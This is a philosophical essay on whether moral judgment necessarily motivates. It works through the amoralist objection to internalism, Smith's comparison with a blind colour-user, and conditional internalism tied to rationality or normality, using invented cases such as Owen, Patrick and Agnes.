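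Internalists don't have to dismiss the question either. Silverstein (1994), in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics*, a review that shares the title of Brink's book, argues that they only place it earlier in a person's reasoning. Suppose, as a simple externalist might, that "I ought to do this" means "This would produce the most pleasure". The amoralist then asks why he should do what produces the most pleasure. An internalist agrees that this is a good question, but holds that a person must answer it before he can accept that he ought to do the act. On either view, Owen can ask why he should care what happens to pigs and get a reply. The externalist lets him ask after he has concluded that eating them is wrong, while the internalist says that he hasn't reached that conclusion until he has some answer.

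The remaining part of Brink's objection is a claim about the amoralist's state of mind. Brink wrote that we can imagine someone who regards moral demands as moral demands, and "not simply as conventional moral demands", and who is still unmoved. Silverstein calls this a bare assertion that will persuade only those who already share Brink's intuitions. It is an assertion, but plenty of people do share the intuition. *The Amoralist Challenge to Internalism* describes an imaginary man who agrees that something would be the right thing to do, then says "But so what?" and explains that he only wants what is best for himself. The writer would be shocked by this man's character, but wouldn't find him incoherent.

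### Verdicts that nobody shares

A second, more definite objection is that the amoralist may hold moral views that nobody around her shares, in which case she can't be reporting theirs. This supports Brink, but Lenman, who replies to the objection, cites Smith's 1994 book for it. The examples already described can be made to fit the objection. Joyce says that Eugenie trusts her own moral verdict over everyone else's, and Svavarsdóttir's Patrick seems to take an independent stand on controversial policies.

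Lenman answers that an outsider reporting a group's code can disagree with the group about what it requires. Suppose Ines has read the commandment to rest more closely than the villagers have, and notices that it covers animals. She tells Agnes that the village's Sunday sheepdog trials are wrong. Nobody else there thinks so, but Ines is still only saying what the village's standard requires, and she may be right. Lenman compares the amoralist to an atheist who thinks he interprets scripture better than believers do. There is nothing mysterious about such an atheist, who needn't believe any of the scripture he interprets.

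This explains small departures from a shared code. Lenman admits it won't explain large ones, but thinks these don't help the externalist, because the more eccentric the amoralist's verdicts are, the less clear it is what she means by them. His example is a man who says that the gods are a gang of malevolent tadpoles. We can understand this as an account of the man's own religion, but if he offered it as an interpretation of St Paul, we wouldn't know what to make of him. There is less room for eccentricity in describing other people's views than in forming one's own.

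Lenman then tries to turn the point against externalism. An amoralist's moral beliefs are cut off from her desires and conduct, whereas a committed person's would affect his whole life. So if externalism were true, he argues, we should be able to make sense of wilder moral views in the amoralist than in the committed person. In fact we can make sense of fewer such views in her. A man who says that it is wicked to step on shadows, and walks a long way round to avoid them, is strange, but we have some idea what he means. If he said the same thing but walked across shadows without a thought, we would wonder what he meant.

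The observation seems right, but an externalist can explain it too. We work out what people mean partly from what they do, so the man's detours are evidence that he uses "wicked" roughly as we do. Without them, we would have only his odd words to go on. But someone could use the word as we do without acting on it, just as a person can be in pain without wincing. The shadow example therefore shows that eccentric moral judgments are harder to recognise in someone they don't move, not that such a person couldn't make them.

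Lenman's two cases also leave out an intermediate one. His outsider accepts the code's authority for the sake of argument and corrects its adherents on details, while his extreme eccentric holds views that we can't connect with morality. Suppose that Owen goes to more lectures and decides that nearly everybody is fundamentally mistaken about morality. He now thinks that only suffering matters, and that it matters equally wherever it occurs and whoever feels it. He concludes that loyalty and property count for nothing in themselves, that letting strangers starve is as bad as killing them, and that eating bacon is worse than most crimes. He argues for these verdicts and withdraws one when a friend finds a flaw in his argument for it. He doesn't act on any of these verdicts, and this doesn't bother him.

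This Owen is unlike the atheist with his scripture, because he says that the code is wrong, not that other people misread it. His verdicts also differ from those in the tadpole case. They are far from common opinion, but suffering is a familiar reason for calling something wrong, and we can follow each step of his reasoning.

An internalist might say that Owen is reporting the views of some smaller group, such as utilitarian philosophers. The inverted-commas use doesn't have to concern conventional opinion, and Silverstein remarks that its essential feature is its dependence on the plain use by others. This is probably the right diagnosis for many students who repeat what they heard in a seminar. But we can ask Owen what he would think if every utilitarian recanted. If he says that they would be making a mistake, and can say what it is, he wasn't reporting their opinion. Also, whoever first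 held the view had no group whose opinion they could report.

A better answer is that Owen is working out what ordinary people's principles imply. Nearly everyone agrees that suffering is bad, and he might think that if they were consistent they would give up the rest of their code. An atheist can argue in the same way that scripture condemns the whole practice of the church. This answer makes sense of Owen's verdicts without attributing any commitment to him. It also covers more cases than one might expect, since moral reformers usually argue from something their opponents accept.

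It also changes the content of the supposed report. We can discover what a group counts as wrong by a survey, or at least by reading its rules carefully. But we would need moral argument to find out what its principles would require after we had removed the inconsistencies, weighed the conflicting principles and thrown out those that rest on errors. Owen would then have to consider the same reasons as a committed utilitarian and defend his conclusion against the same objections. They would differ only in that the committed utilitarian cares. If that difference is enough to turn a moral judgment into a report about other people's principles, the reply presupposes internalism, and the inverted commas no longer provide independent support for it.

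So the inverted-commas reply, if it relies on the use Hare described, doesn't cover an amoralist who rejects the whole code on the basis of argument. Internalists can still deny that Owen makes moral judgments, but they need another account of what he is doing.

### Judging from the moral point of view

Perhaps Owen is saying how things look from a point of view he doesn't share. A chess teacher can say that White ought to castle without caring who wins. Ronald Milo, an externalist, proposed a similar view in his 1981 paper "Moral Indifference", which Lenman discusses in a note. On Milo's account, the amoralist makes judgments about what is good "from the moral point of view", and these can be correct whether or not she cares about morality. He even imagined that other people might consult her as an expert.

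Milo also explained why "It's wrong, but I don't care" sounds odd. The philosopher Paul Grice had distinguished between what a sentence implies and what a speaker conveys by uttering it. Someone who says she has read some of your book normally conveys that she hasn't read all of it, but she can add "in fact, all of it" without contradicting herself. Milo thought that, similarly, someone who calls an act wrong normally conveys that she isn't indifferent to it, though her sentence doesn't imply this. If he is right, the oddness that internalists rely on comes from how we use moral sentences in conversation.

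Lenman replies that appealing to the moral point of view doesn't explain what the sentence does imply. The moral point of view might be that of the conventionally good person, but then the amoralist is reporting conventional opinion, as the internalist said. It might be that of the person who really is good, but then we have to ask by whose standards she is good. Lenman says that if the answer is "by my own", we have accepted internalism, and if it is "by the standards of morality", the explanation is circular. Milo also appealed to the point of view of an ideally rational person. Lenman thinks this raises the same difficulty again, because we must then explain what it is to judge a thing rational while being indifferent to it.

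Owen can identify the good person by his own standards, meaning his own beliefs about what goodness is. But this shows that he must care about being good only if a person's own standards necessarily engage his desires, which an externalist denies. The circularity is a more serious problem. "Wrong from the moral point of view" does seem to mean little more than "morally wrong", so Milo's phrase can't explain what the amoralist's judgment is about. The chess teacher doesn't have this problem, because the rules of the game determine what counts as winning and we can state them without using the word "ought".

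Externalists could try to supply the equivalent of the rules by saying that an act's being wrong just is its causing needless suffering, or its having some other property that we can describe in non-moral terms. Lenman asks whether this is meant to be what "wrong" means. If it is, amoralists are certainly possible, because anyone can know that an act causes needless suffering and not care. But he thinks that the dispute is then only about how to use a word, and that we would still want another word for saying that something is to be avoided. If it isn't, the externalist still has to say what Owen thinks about an act, beyond its causing suffering, when he thinks it wrong. Lenman says that nobody has given a plausible account of this without bringing in motivation.

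This is his best argument, and it doesn't rely on inverted commas. Externalists need to give an explanation, but the argument doesn't show that they can't. It would be unreasonable to insist on a definition, since we have beliefs about causes and numbers without being able to define either in other terms. Owen's use of "wrong" also has a good deal of structure. He thinks that an act can't be wrong unless something about it makes it wrong, that two acts alike in every other respect can't differ in wrongness, and that anyone who does wrong without excuse deserves blame. These beliefs may not amount to a definition, but they give his judgments some content.

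Silverstein suggests how an internalist could adopt the idea of judging from a point of view. He proposes that accepting "I ought to help" involves intending to help if, and only if, one takes considerations about other people to be decisive. An egoist doesn't take them to be decisive, so he can accept the sentence without intending to help. He is still expressing his own view about what to do when those considerations are decisive, for instance when all his options are equally good for him. Silverstein calls this a form of internalism because it keeps a conditional conceptual link between accepting the judgment and intending to act.

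This describes Owen better than the inverted-commas reply does, since on this account he can have moral opinions that nobody shares. But it gives Brink much of what he wanted. Someone who never takes other people's interests to be decisive could make genuine moral judgments all his life without being moved by one, and internalism as defined here would then be false.

### Does each side assume its conclusion?

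Lenman accuses Brink of begging the question, because an amoralist who makes genuine moral judgments is conceivable if and only if externalism is true, which is what is in dispute. Klassen goes further, concluding that the argument from the amoralist isn't really an argument. Brink asserts that the amoralist is conceivable, internalists deny it, and each side describes the same person in terms the other rejects.

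Put like that, the charge would prove too much, because every counterexample is possible if and only if the thesis it is aimed at is false. Many philosophers long thought that knowledge is justified true belief. Then Edmund Gettier described people whose justified beliefs were true only by luck, and most readers agreed that these people didn't know. Replying that such cases are conceivable if and only if the old definition is wrong would have been a poor defence of it. Gettier's cases were persuasive because people with no stake in the matter, and even some who had accepted the definition, could see that luck had intervened.

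Brink's argument is weaker than Gettier's because people don't agree about his amoralist as they do about Gettier's cases. Silverstein doesn't share Brink's intuition, and internalists have an opposing one. Bromwich imagines that, just before the polls close, you persuade a friend that he morally ought to vote. He thanks you for settling the matter and says he is going home to bed, because he doesn't see why the fact that he ought to vote gives him any motive to do so. She expects that this would baffle you. It probably would, but people can be baffled by something possible, and she grants in a note that such examples are far from decisive. If Brink begs the question by insisting that he can conceive of the amoralist, so does an internalist who insists that nobody can.

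When intuitions conflict, philosophers often argue about who has the burden of proof. Brink's side can say that there is no obvious contradiction in describing someone who accepts a moral claim but doesn't care, so anyone who sees one should point it out. Internalists can say that their view has been dominant since Plato. Klassen finds neither argument convincing and remarks that trying to shift the burden is generally an admission that one can't refute the opponent.

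Svavarsdóttir gave a more careful argument about the burden, as Bromwich explains. Both sides can explain Patrick's behaviour. The externalist says Patrick has judged that he should help and doesn't want to do what he should. The internalist says Patrick hasn't really made that judgment, or has some motivation that something else defeats. But the internalist must also say that the externalist's explanation couldn't be correct under any circumstances. Svavarsdóttir holds that whoever rules out a competing explanation that isn't obviously defective takes on the burden of arguing against it.

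Bromwich answers with a different example, in which Patrick's twin sister Patricia hears the same appeal, agrees that she is obliged to help, and helps. Patricia's judgment may have brought the motivation with it, or she may have had a separate desire to be moral, and the internalist can accept either explanation as coherent. According to Bromwich, the externalist has to reject the first explanation, so this time the burden is on the externalist.

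The two cases aren't quite parallel. Rejecting internalism only requires denying that moral judgment always and necessarily brings motivation, so an externalist can allow that it did in Patricia. An externalist like Shafer-Landau, who rejects the Humean theory, could accept that her judgment moved her without any further desire. The internalist can't accept the corresponding story about Patrick, so Svavarsdóttir seems right that the internalist excludes more. This is a reason to want an argument for internalism, perhaps before believing it, but not a reason to think that Patrick has made a moral judgment.

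### What it takes to understand "wrong"

Bromwich thinks that a disagreement about understanding underlies the dispute about conceivability. An example of an amoralist refutes internalism only if we can believe in the person and internalists can't account for her. We can easily believe in someone who seems adept with moral words and is unmoved. But externalists also argue that her judgments are genuine, because she applies "right" and "wrong" to the same things as other people. They assume that anyone who applies a concept correctly understands it. Internalists don't accept this, because they think that part of understanding a moral judgment is being moved by it. Bromwich thinks the examples persuade us only because they contain the externalist's assumption, unstated.

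Bromwich argues against the assumption with a nonmoral case taken from the philosopher Tyler Burge. A man she calls Albert can pick out sofas as well as anybody, but he has come to believe that they are works of art or religious objects, and that the common belief that they are for sitting on is a delusion. He admits that people have sat on a few of them, but he thinks that most would collapse. Albert applies the word correctly but denies something essential to being a sofa, so Bromwich concludes that he doesn't understand the concept. If correct application isn't enough for understanding the concept of a sofa, it isn't enough for understanding the concept of wrongness either, and an internalist can say this without assuming internalism.

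Albert shows that someone can apply a word correctly and still have a defective understanding of it. His example doesn't help much with Patrick, who has no strange theory about obligations. Bromwich recognises this difference, and says that the example only has to undermine the externalist's assumption that correct application is enough for understanding. But externalists can drop that assumption and ask for more. Albert would fail a stricter test if asked what sofas are for, whereas Patrick also draws the usual conclusions from moral claims and sees what counts as an objection to them.

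It is also doubtful that Albert's misunderstanding stops him from having beliefs about sofas. He wrongly thinks that sofas are religious objects, so the belief must be about sofas. If he were talking about something else, he might be right, and there would be nothing to correct. Someone could likewise say that Patrick has an incomplete grasp of obligation, because he doesn't see its importance, but still judges that he has an obligation. Internalism requires that without motivation there is no judgment at all, which is more than a defect in his understanding.

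Bromwich considers a further challenge, for which she cites Shafer-Landau. If the amoralist says all the normal things about morality and lacks only the disposition to act, internalists need to explain why that lack means he hasn't made a moral judgment. Answering that moral judgments by definition come with motivation would beg the question. Bromwich replies that internalists can draw on other views they hold. Expressivists can take a complete absence of motivation as evidence that Patrick lacks the attitude in question, and cognitivists who reject the Humean theory can take it as evidence that he lacks the belief. Neither view follows from internalism, so she thinks neither begs the question.

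Expressivism and anti-Humeanism don't follow from internalism, but that isn't enough to make the defence independent of it. The best-known argument for expressivism has internalism as a premise, and an expressivist who relied on it couldn't then use expressivism to dismiss Patrick. He would need other grounds, such as Mackie's doubts about objective values or the difficulty of saying what moral beliefs are about. Anti-Humeans have the same problem if they think that moral beliefs motivate mainly because moral judgments always seem to. An internalist who has other grounds can reasonably conclude that Patrick doesn't make moral judgments. But then those grounds refute Brink, and someone who doesn't accept them has been given no reason to think that Patrick misunderstands the word "obligation".

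## Smith's comparison with a blind speaker's colour words

Before Bromwich, Michael Smith challenged the idea that applying a term correctly is enough for understanding it. His example in *The Moral Problem* (1994) is someone who has never seen a colour but need not have any false beliefs about colours. This person is closer to Patrick than Bromwich's Albert is, since Albert can pick out sofas but believes something absurd about them.

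Galvão (2022), in *Motivação Moral*, goes through the argument. Imagine that Ruth has been blind from birth but has a reliable way of applying colour words. Perhaps an instrument converts the light that objects reflect into vibrations against her skin. She calls all green things "green" and nothing else, and she does as well with the other colours. Smith's argument then has five steps:

1. Philosophers disagree about whether Ruth has colour concepts. Some think that having the right visual experiences in the right conditions is part of having them, and others deny it.
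2. Those who deny it might argue that Ruth must have the concepts because she uses the words reliably.
3. That argument is weak. Both sides already agree that she is reliable, and their dispute is about whether reliability is enough.
4. Brink's amoralist uses "right" and "wrong" reliably, and the dispute about her is whether having moral concepts also requires being motivated in the right conditions.
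5. So her reliable use doesn't show that she makes moral judgments.

In this comparison, being motivated corresponds to having visual experiences, and applying "wrong" to the same acts as other people corresponds to sorting objects by colour. Someone who has mastered a word has the concept it expresses, and so makes the same judgment as other people when saying "Grass is green" or "Lying is wrong". The internalist thinks that mastering "wrong" takes motivation as well as reliable use, just as some philosophers think that mastering "green" takes sight as well as reliable use. Both requirements apply only "in the right conditions". A sighted person in a dark cellar sees nothing green but still has the concept, and Smith makes a similar allowance for people whose motivation fails because they are depressed or weak-willed.

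Bromwich quotes Smith's verdict that amoralists at best "try to make moral judgements but fail". This differs from Hare's diagnosis, because a person who tries and fails need not be reporting anyone's opinion. It therefore covers a version of Owen who has rejected the whole accepted code by argument. But it leaves open what he believes. If Ruth doesn't judge that grass is green, we can say what she believes instead, perhaps that it has the property which makes sighted people say "green". We can't describe Owen's belief in this way, because he isn't relying on other people's verdicts. Smith could say that Owen believes eating bacon causes great suffering for a trivial benefit, and then attaches a word he hasn't mastered to this belief.

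Smith thought his comparison left the two sides at a stalemate. At most, it shows that accurate use of moral words is not enough to prove that someone makes moral judgments. It doesn't show that motivation is necessary, or even that Ruth lacks colour concepts. To get past the stalemate, Smith offered a separate argument about people whose motivation changes when they change their minds.

Accuracy is also harder to measure in morality. We can check Ruth's use of "green" against what sighted people say, because they nearly always agree. People who care deeply about morality disagree about abortion and eating meat, so the amoralist has no similar standard to match. The way Owen reasons with "wrong" is better evidence that he understands it. An internalist can answer that good reasoning isn't enough either, but that leaves open what else Owen needs.

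### The burden of proof

Svavarsdóttir thinks that, even in a stalemate, internalists owe externalists an argument, because they rule out the externalist's explanation of Patrick in advance. *Svavarsdóttir's Burden* (2012) describes her argument as especially interesting because it doesn't rest on intuitions about whether amoralists are possible. She describes only Patrick's observable behaviour, in terms that both sides accept. Wallace (2001) notes that she finds the externalist explanation more plausible, but that her argument doesn't depend on this.

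An internalist might reply that motivation is part of the concept of a moral judgment. But internalists have often used their thesis as a test that any account of moral concepts must pass. An expressivist who rejects every account that leaves room for Patrick, and then observes that Patrick is impossible on the remaining accounts, has argued in a circle. Svavarsdóttir (2001), replying to her critics, says that internalists would have to show that their thesis follows from the best account of moral concepts, and so can't also use it to select that account. She takes a similar line on the inverted-commas reply. According to Wallace, she thinks it is an unnatural reading of someone like Patrick, which we should accept only if we have independent grounds for thinking that nobody can acknowledge a moral requirement and remain unmoved.

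Johnson (2001) objects that investigators judge a hypothesis by how well it explains a pattern. If internalism best explains the general pattern of judgment and motivation, one odd case shouldn't make its rival a serious option again. Svavarsdóttir answers that we also investigate single events, such as a mysterious death or the collapse of a bridge. She agrees that the explanation of one event should fit what we know about others. But she objects that internalists dismiss the externalist's explanation as incoherent, which a better fit with the pattern wouldn't justify. Even if nearly everyone who judges an act wrong has some motive to avoid it, that can't show that exceptions are impossible.

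Johnson also points out that Svavarsdóttir reports Patrick's agreement without giving the conversation, and that a description can seem coherent because it leaves out details. This is a fair warning about all examples of this kind, but he doesn't name anything Patrick might say or do that would make the case incoherent.

Johnson's main objection concerns Virginia, who asks Patrick for help. She can see that Patrick has no desire to be moral, yet she keeps appealing to moral considerations. Johnson says that if she thought these moved only people with that desire, she might as well argue with a stone. He concludes that she must think moral considerations can motivate on their own. Svavarsdóttir doubts that people usually persist with someone like Patrick. Those who do may hope that he will connect emotionally with what they describe, or may assume that a man who bothers to make a moral judgment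 has some commitment to morality. Johnson's own account of what Virginia would say next fits the first explanation well. He imagines her dwelling on the cruelty of the persecution and the degrading treatment of the victims, and such details can move a person to pity whether or not he thinks he has an obligation.

Galvão supports Svavarsdóttir's conclusion with a more general rule, which he calls Leibnizian. Whoever denies that something is conceptually possible has to argue for the denial, and until they do we are justified in believing that it is possible. The rule causes trouble when applied to claims of necessity, such as internalism. On the usual view, such a claim is either true in every possible case or true in none, so if internalism is possibly true, it is true. An internalist could then ask us to presume that internalism is possible, and we would have to accept both internalism and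 the possibility of the amoralist. Galvão could limit the rule to descriptions of particular people, such as Patrick, but he would need to explain why it applies to them and not to general claims.

Svavarsdóttir's version is safer because it is a weaker claim. Wallace accepts it, although he defends a different form of internalism. It is hard to see a good reply to it, because many competent people find nothing incoherent in the externalist's account of Patrick, so anyone who calls the account incoherent should explain why. Until someone does, a person with no settled view about moral concepts could reasonably stay undecided about Patrick.

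### What the amoralist lacks

The comparison with colour might supply the argument that internalists need. Someone who denies that Ruth judges grass to be green also rules out a natural explanation of what she says, but they can give a reason, since Ruth doesn't know what green looks like. They would have to add that this knowledge is essential to the concept, but it is harder to find anything comparable that Patrick doesn't know.

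Grass looks green to most people, and this experience comes before their judgment that it is green and is their evidence for it. Marta's motive to avoid meat, by contrast, came from her judgment that eating it is wrong, and it didn't reveal the wrongness to her. If she lost the motive, she would still have her reasons for the judgment, which concern what happens to the pigs. Someone who loses her sight loses her usual way of telling what colour things are, but Patrick may know as much as Virginia does about the persecution and why it is unjust.

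Internalists could compare colour experience with an emotion instead. Virginia's indignation might present the persecution to her as unjust, much as sight presents grass as green, and Patrick apparently feels none. This parallel is closer, and a person who had never felt guilt or indignation might well understand wrongness poorly. But it supports only the claim that a person needs to have had certain emotions at some time, whereas internalism requires motivation with every moral judgment. An expressivist would say that the motive is part of the judgment and was never meant to be evidence. That may be true, but the comparison with colour doesn't support it, since judging that grass is green doesn't consist in seeing it.

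Smith's speaker also has to be blind from birth. If Ruth had lost her sight at forty, hardly anyone would deny that she still has the concept of green. Many of the amoralists in this literature, such as Joyce's Eugenie, resemble someone who went blind later in life. Patrick says that he gave up trying to live by moral standards long ago, so presumably he once tried. Galvão reports a case of Russ Shafer-Landau's in which a person stops caring about moral considerations after a trauma but keeps her moral opinions. If the comparison holds, all these people have moral concepts and can make moral judgments that no longer move them. Internalists can say that people lose moral concepts, unlike colour concepts, when they lose the response that goes with them, but then they can't appeal to colour for support.

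Owen raises a similar problem if he is indifferent only about meat. Someone who has seen green things can judge that a house she has never visited has a green door. Likewise, Owen could have learned what "wrong" means from cases that do move him, such as broken promises, and then applied the word to a case that doesn't. Galvão distinguishes this limited amoralist from one who is never moved by any moral belief, and notes that internalists must call both impossible. Smith's comparison helps internalists only against someone who has never been moved by any moral judgment.

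### If human responses define moral properties

Wrongness might be more like colour than it first appears. On a common view, being green is looking green to normal observers in normal light. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* describes similar accounts of moral facts, which attract many philosophers. On these accounts, moral facts reduce to, or are constituted by, facts about our responses. Their defenders usually privilege some responses rather than counting all our actual ones. One such account might say that an act is wrong if and only if informed and impartial people would disapprove of it.

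Disapproving of an act normally involves some motivation to avoid or prevent it, but whether internalism follows from the definition depends on whose responses it mentions. If they are those of informed and impartial people, Patrick can believe that such people would disapprove of his refusal to help without disapproving of it himself, just as Ruth can believe that grass looks green to people who can see. In another of Shafer-Landau's cases, which Galvão also reports, a student becomes a relativist and adopts a cruder definition, on which whatever her society condemns is wrong. She concludes that extramarital sex is wrong because her society condemns it, but she feels alienated from her society and has no motivation to oppose extramarital sex. If her theory were true, her conclusion would be a moral judgment with the same truth conditions as one of Ines's reports about the village. The inverted-commas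 use and the plain use would then have the same truth conditions, and people could make moral judgments all their lives without being moved.

If instead the definition mentions the judge's own responses, so that "Gambling is wrong" means "I disapprove of gambling", then internalism nearly follows, though a person can still be mistaken about her own attitudes. A woman might believe she disapproves of gambling because her parents did, and discover at the races that she doesn't mind it. Another well-known problem with this definition is that if Agnes says Sunday washing is wrong and Tom says it isn't, they aren't contradicting each other, because each is describing their own attitudes.

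Skorupski (2001) connects moral obligation with a response through the idea of blame. He thinks anyone who understands what a duty is will accept that a person who fails in one is blameworthy, meaning that it is reasonable to blame him. We can then ask Patrick whether he is blameworthy for not helping. If he says no, we may begin to doubt that he thinks he has a duty. If he says yes, he still needn't feel guilty, because a person can believe a feeling would be reasonable without having it, just as he can believe he did something shameful without feeling ashamed.

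Skorupski then argues that it can't be reasonable to blame someone for doing what he had most reason to do. If Patrick is blameworthy, he should therefore conclude that he has most reason to help, but he could accept this and still ask why it should matter to him. If he rejects the argument, he probably regards blame as a useful way of managing people, and Skorupski is unsure whether he would then understand blameworthiness. Svavarsdóttir doubts both links in the argument. She asks, for instance, whether someone could coherently think that blaming people is always unreasonable and still believe in duties. Even if the links are weaker than Skorupski thinks, his questions are a much stricter test of mastery than sorting acts into right and wrong, and Patrick could pass it without being motivated. Skorupski finds Patrick surprising, but accepts that he is conceptually possible.

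Lenman describes a case in which lacking the response does seem to rule out the judgment. He imagines alien scientists who don't eat and know nothing of animals that do. They study a property that turns out to belong to exactly the things we find delicious. Chefs on Earth would be excited by their findings, but we wouldn't say the aliens had judged anything delicious. He is right about the aliens, but they have never heard of enjoying food, whereas Patrick knows how people respond when someone neglects an obligation. A closer parallel to Patrick would be a man born without a sense of taste who has worked for years in restaurants.

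We would still hesitate if this man called a soup delicious, though we wouldn't hesitate if Ruth told us a door was green. Calling a soup delicious usually conveys that the speaker has tasted and enjoyed it, while calling a door green doesn't convey that the speaker has seen it. Internalists need "wrong" to resemble "delicious" in requiring a response from the speaker. "It's wrong, but I don't mind" sounds almost as odd as "It's delicious, but I don't like it". But people often come to judge an act wrong because of an argument, as Owen did at his lecture, and hardly anyone comes to find a soup delicious that way.

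## Does moral judgment motivate only the rational or the normal?

Smith defended what he called the practicality requirement, on which, necessarily, someone who judges that it is right for her to do something in her circumstances is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. James Dreier had already proposed, in 1990, that the connection holds for people who are psychologically normal. Both views are forms of conditional internalism. They allow that someone can make a genuine moral judgment and be completely unmoved by it, if she is irrational (for Smith) or abnormal (for Dreier). This makes internalism easier to defend, but the thesis now depends on what counts as irrational or abnormal, and on whether a person could count as either for some reason other than being unmoved.

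### Depression and listlessness

Internalists needed a condition because people who care about morality, or did until recently, can fail to be motivated by their moral judgments. Michael Stocker discussed such people in 1979, and Alfred Mele wrote about their listlessness in 1996. Suppose Agnes has visited a housebound friend every week for years. Then her husband dies and she becomes severely depressed. She still thinks she ought to visit, but the thought no longer inclines her to go at all, and it wouldn't even if the friend lived next door.

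Anyone who holds that moral judgment always motivates has to say that Agnes no longer judges that she ought to visit. That is hard to believe. She hasn't changed her mind about her friend, or about what friends owe each other. If she recovers, she will start visiting again without anyone having to persuade her that she should. She isn't reporting other people's opinion either, since she would still think she ought to go if the whole village told her not to bother. Millar (2005), in *Making Moral Judgements*, defends a version of internalism, but he admits that people in this state are often well aware of their failings, and that at least some of them appear to make genuine moral judgments.

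Judgments about one's own good support the same conclusion. Galvão reports Shafer-Landau's argument that a deeply depressed person may think she should exercise, or get out of the house more, and have no inclination to do either. Hardly anyone would say she has stopped believing that exercise would be good for her. It would be odd if her judgments about what she owes her friends worked quite differently.

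The practicality requirement counts Agnes as irrational. Smith describes the requirement as "wide-scope", which means that it applies to a combination of states. It is irrational to judge an act right while having no motive to do it, but the requirement doesn't settle which of the two should change. Agnes would presumably do better to recover her motive, but a man who wrongly thinks that dancing is sinful, and has no wish to avoid it, could become consistent by giving up the belief.

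### Can "rational" be defined independently?

When Smith explains practical irrationality, he usually gives examples, such as weakness of will, apathy and despair, and adds "or the like". Alexander Miller pointed out in 2003 that the thesis is in danger of becoming trivial unless Smith says more. Galvão sets out Miller's reasoning, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Necessarily, anyone who judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it, unless she is practically irrational.
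2. To be practically irrational is to suffer from weakness of will, apathy, despair, or anything else that breaks the connection between moral judgment and motivation.
3. So, necessarily, anyone who judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it, unless something breaks the connection between her judgment and her motivation.

The third statement is true, but no externalist would deny it. It is like saying that a match always lights when struck unless something prevents it. Adina Roskies made a related complaint, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If being practically rational just means wanting to act as one judges best, the requirement only defines "practically rational" and isn't specifically about morality. It would apply equally to someone who thinks the best way to spend an evening is to practise the piano.

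Smith does have a general theory of rationality, which Strandberg (2024) sets out in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*. A fully rational person has no false beliefs and every relevant true one, deliberates correctly, and has a coherent and unified set of desires. According to Smith, to judge that an act is right is to believe that one would want it done if one were fully rational. He compares two people who both believe they would want to help a stranger if they were fully rational, only one of whom actually wants to help. The other person's mind is less coherent, because he lacks a desire that he thinks he would have if he were fully rational. Since coherence is a standard for all beliefs and desires, this seems to be the independent definition that Miller asked for.

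Strandberg objects that Smith uses two ideas of rationality. In the first, a person is rational if she is fully informed and her desires cohere with one another. In the comparison of the two people, a person is rational if her desires match her beliefs about what she would want in that ideal state. These ideas can conflict. Suppose Marta wrongly believes that she would want to give up singing if her desires were fully coherent. If she comes to want to give it up, that desire matches her belief, but her desires as a whole may become less coherent. Strandberg also complains that nobody has clearly explained how a desire can cohere with a belief, given how different their roles are.

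The practicality requirement has to rely on either rationality or normality, and neither gives Smith quite what he wants. If "rational" means fully informed and coherent, the connection between judgment and motivation holds. A person with no false beliefs who thinks that her fully rational self would want to help must be right, and since she is fully rational, she wants to help. But nobody has ever been rational in this sense. Virginia, who risks her position for a victim of persecution, would be as irrational as Patrick, and the requirement would predict nothing about either.

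Suppose instead that "rational" means having desires that match one's beliefs about what one would want if one were ideal. Since Smith thinks that judging an act right is having such a belief, a rational person is someone who wants to do what she judges right. This is almost the definition that made the thesis trivial. Smith adds that failing to be like this is a defect of reason, of the same kind as holding inconsistent beliefs. That is a substantial claim, and an externalist can reject it without denying anything about how people behave. She can say that a person who believes he would want to help if he were ideal, but doesn't want to help, has made no mistake in reasoning, though he may be a worse person for it.

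Strandberg adds that a person could meet the matching standard and still be depressed or have incoherent desires, so the standard doesn't exclude the conditions Smith had in mind. This seems less worrying, because a depressed person whose desires still match her moral judgments is no problem for internalism. Smith only needs it to be true that depression can cause a mismatch, and it plainly can.

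Strandberg thinks Smith cannot avoid the need for a theory of rationality by borrowing Tresan's idea that a belief counts as moral only when motivation accompanies it. We might well refuse to call a belief "moral" if no motivation came with it, but it is much harder to see why we would call a belief "moral" because it would motivate the believer if she were rational, unless something in its content explained this. So the condition about rationality leads Smith back to the claim that moral judgments are about what we would want if we were rational.

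Smith holds that a judgment about what one has reason to do concerns what one's fully rational self would advise, not what that self would do. His best-known example is a squash player who has lost so humiliatingly that he wants to hit his opponent in the face with the racket. If he were fully rational, he would be calm and would walk over and shake hands. But if he tries that in his present mood, he will hit the man, so his fully rational self would want him to leave the court. Smith thinks that ignoring advice tailored to one's own situation is a clear failure of coherence.

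Strandberg replies that advice of this kind depends on the recipient's faults. Two people in the same situation but with different tempers could have different moral reasons, although Smith wanted moral judgments to be about objective facts that don't vary with what people happen to want. One could count a person's temper as part of his situation. Strandberg finds this strained, but it doesn't seem so strange to say that a man who knows he is about to lose control ought to leave, while a calmer man in his place ought to shake hands.

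### Who counts as normal?

Dreier's condition may seem simpler, since we don't need a theory of reason to see that Agnes is unwell, but it is hard to say what "normal" means. If it means usual, internalism becomes the claim that most people are motivated by their moral judgments. Externalists such as Brink accept that claim, and it doesn't make the connection necessary. If "normal" means being as a moral judge ought to be, and that includes being moved by one's judgments, internalism has the same problem as the claim that a match lights unless something prevents it.

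The remaining possibility is that a normal person is one without a mental disorder. This definition is not trivial, because we can often tell whether someone meets it without asking about her moral motivation. But some mentally healthy people seem not to be moved by some of their moral judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has spent twenty years helping the sick and the poor because she judges that she morally ought to. One day she concludes that she has done enough, and her motivation stops. She still judges that she ought to do the work, and she is neither depressed nor generally apathetic.

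An internalist may wonder whether she still makes this judgment. "I've done enough" could mean that she has fulfilled her duty, in which case her judgment and her motivation have changed together. The example is more convincing if she rejects that interpretation. She might say that nobody fulfills a duty like this in twenty years, that other people who stop are wrong to, and that she has stopped anyway and doesn't intend to think about it any more. We may disapprove of her, but we would not think she was ill.

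Galvão gives two further cases from Shafer-Landau. In one, a person adopts a moral theory so demanding that she can't always bring herself to comply, perhaps because it requires her to give nearly everything away. It seems possible that some of its demands don't motivate her at all. In the other, a person would die if she did what is right, and fear removes her motive to do it. An internalist can say that she still had the moral motive but the fear outweighed it. This is plausible for most frightened people, but less so for someone who calmly decides in advance that she won't make a certain sacrifice.

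### Asking Patrick

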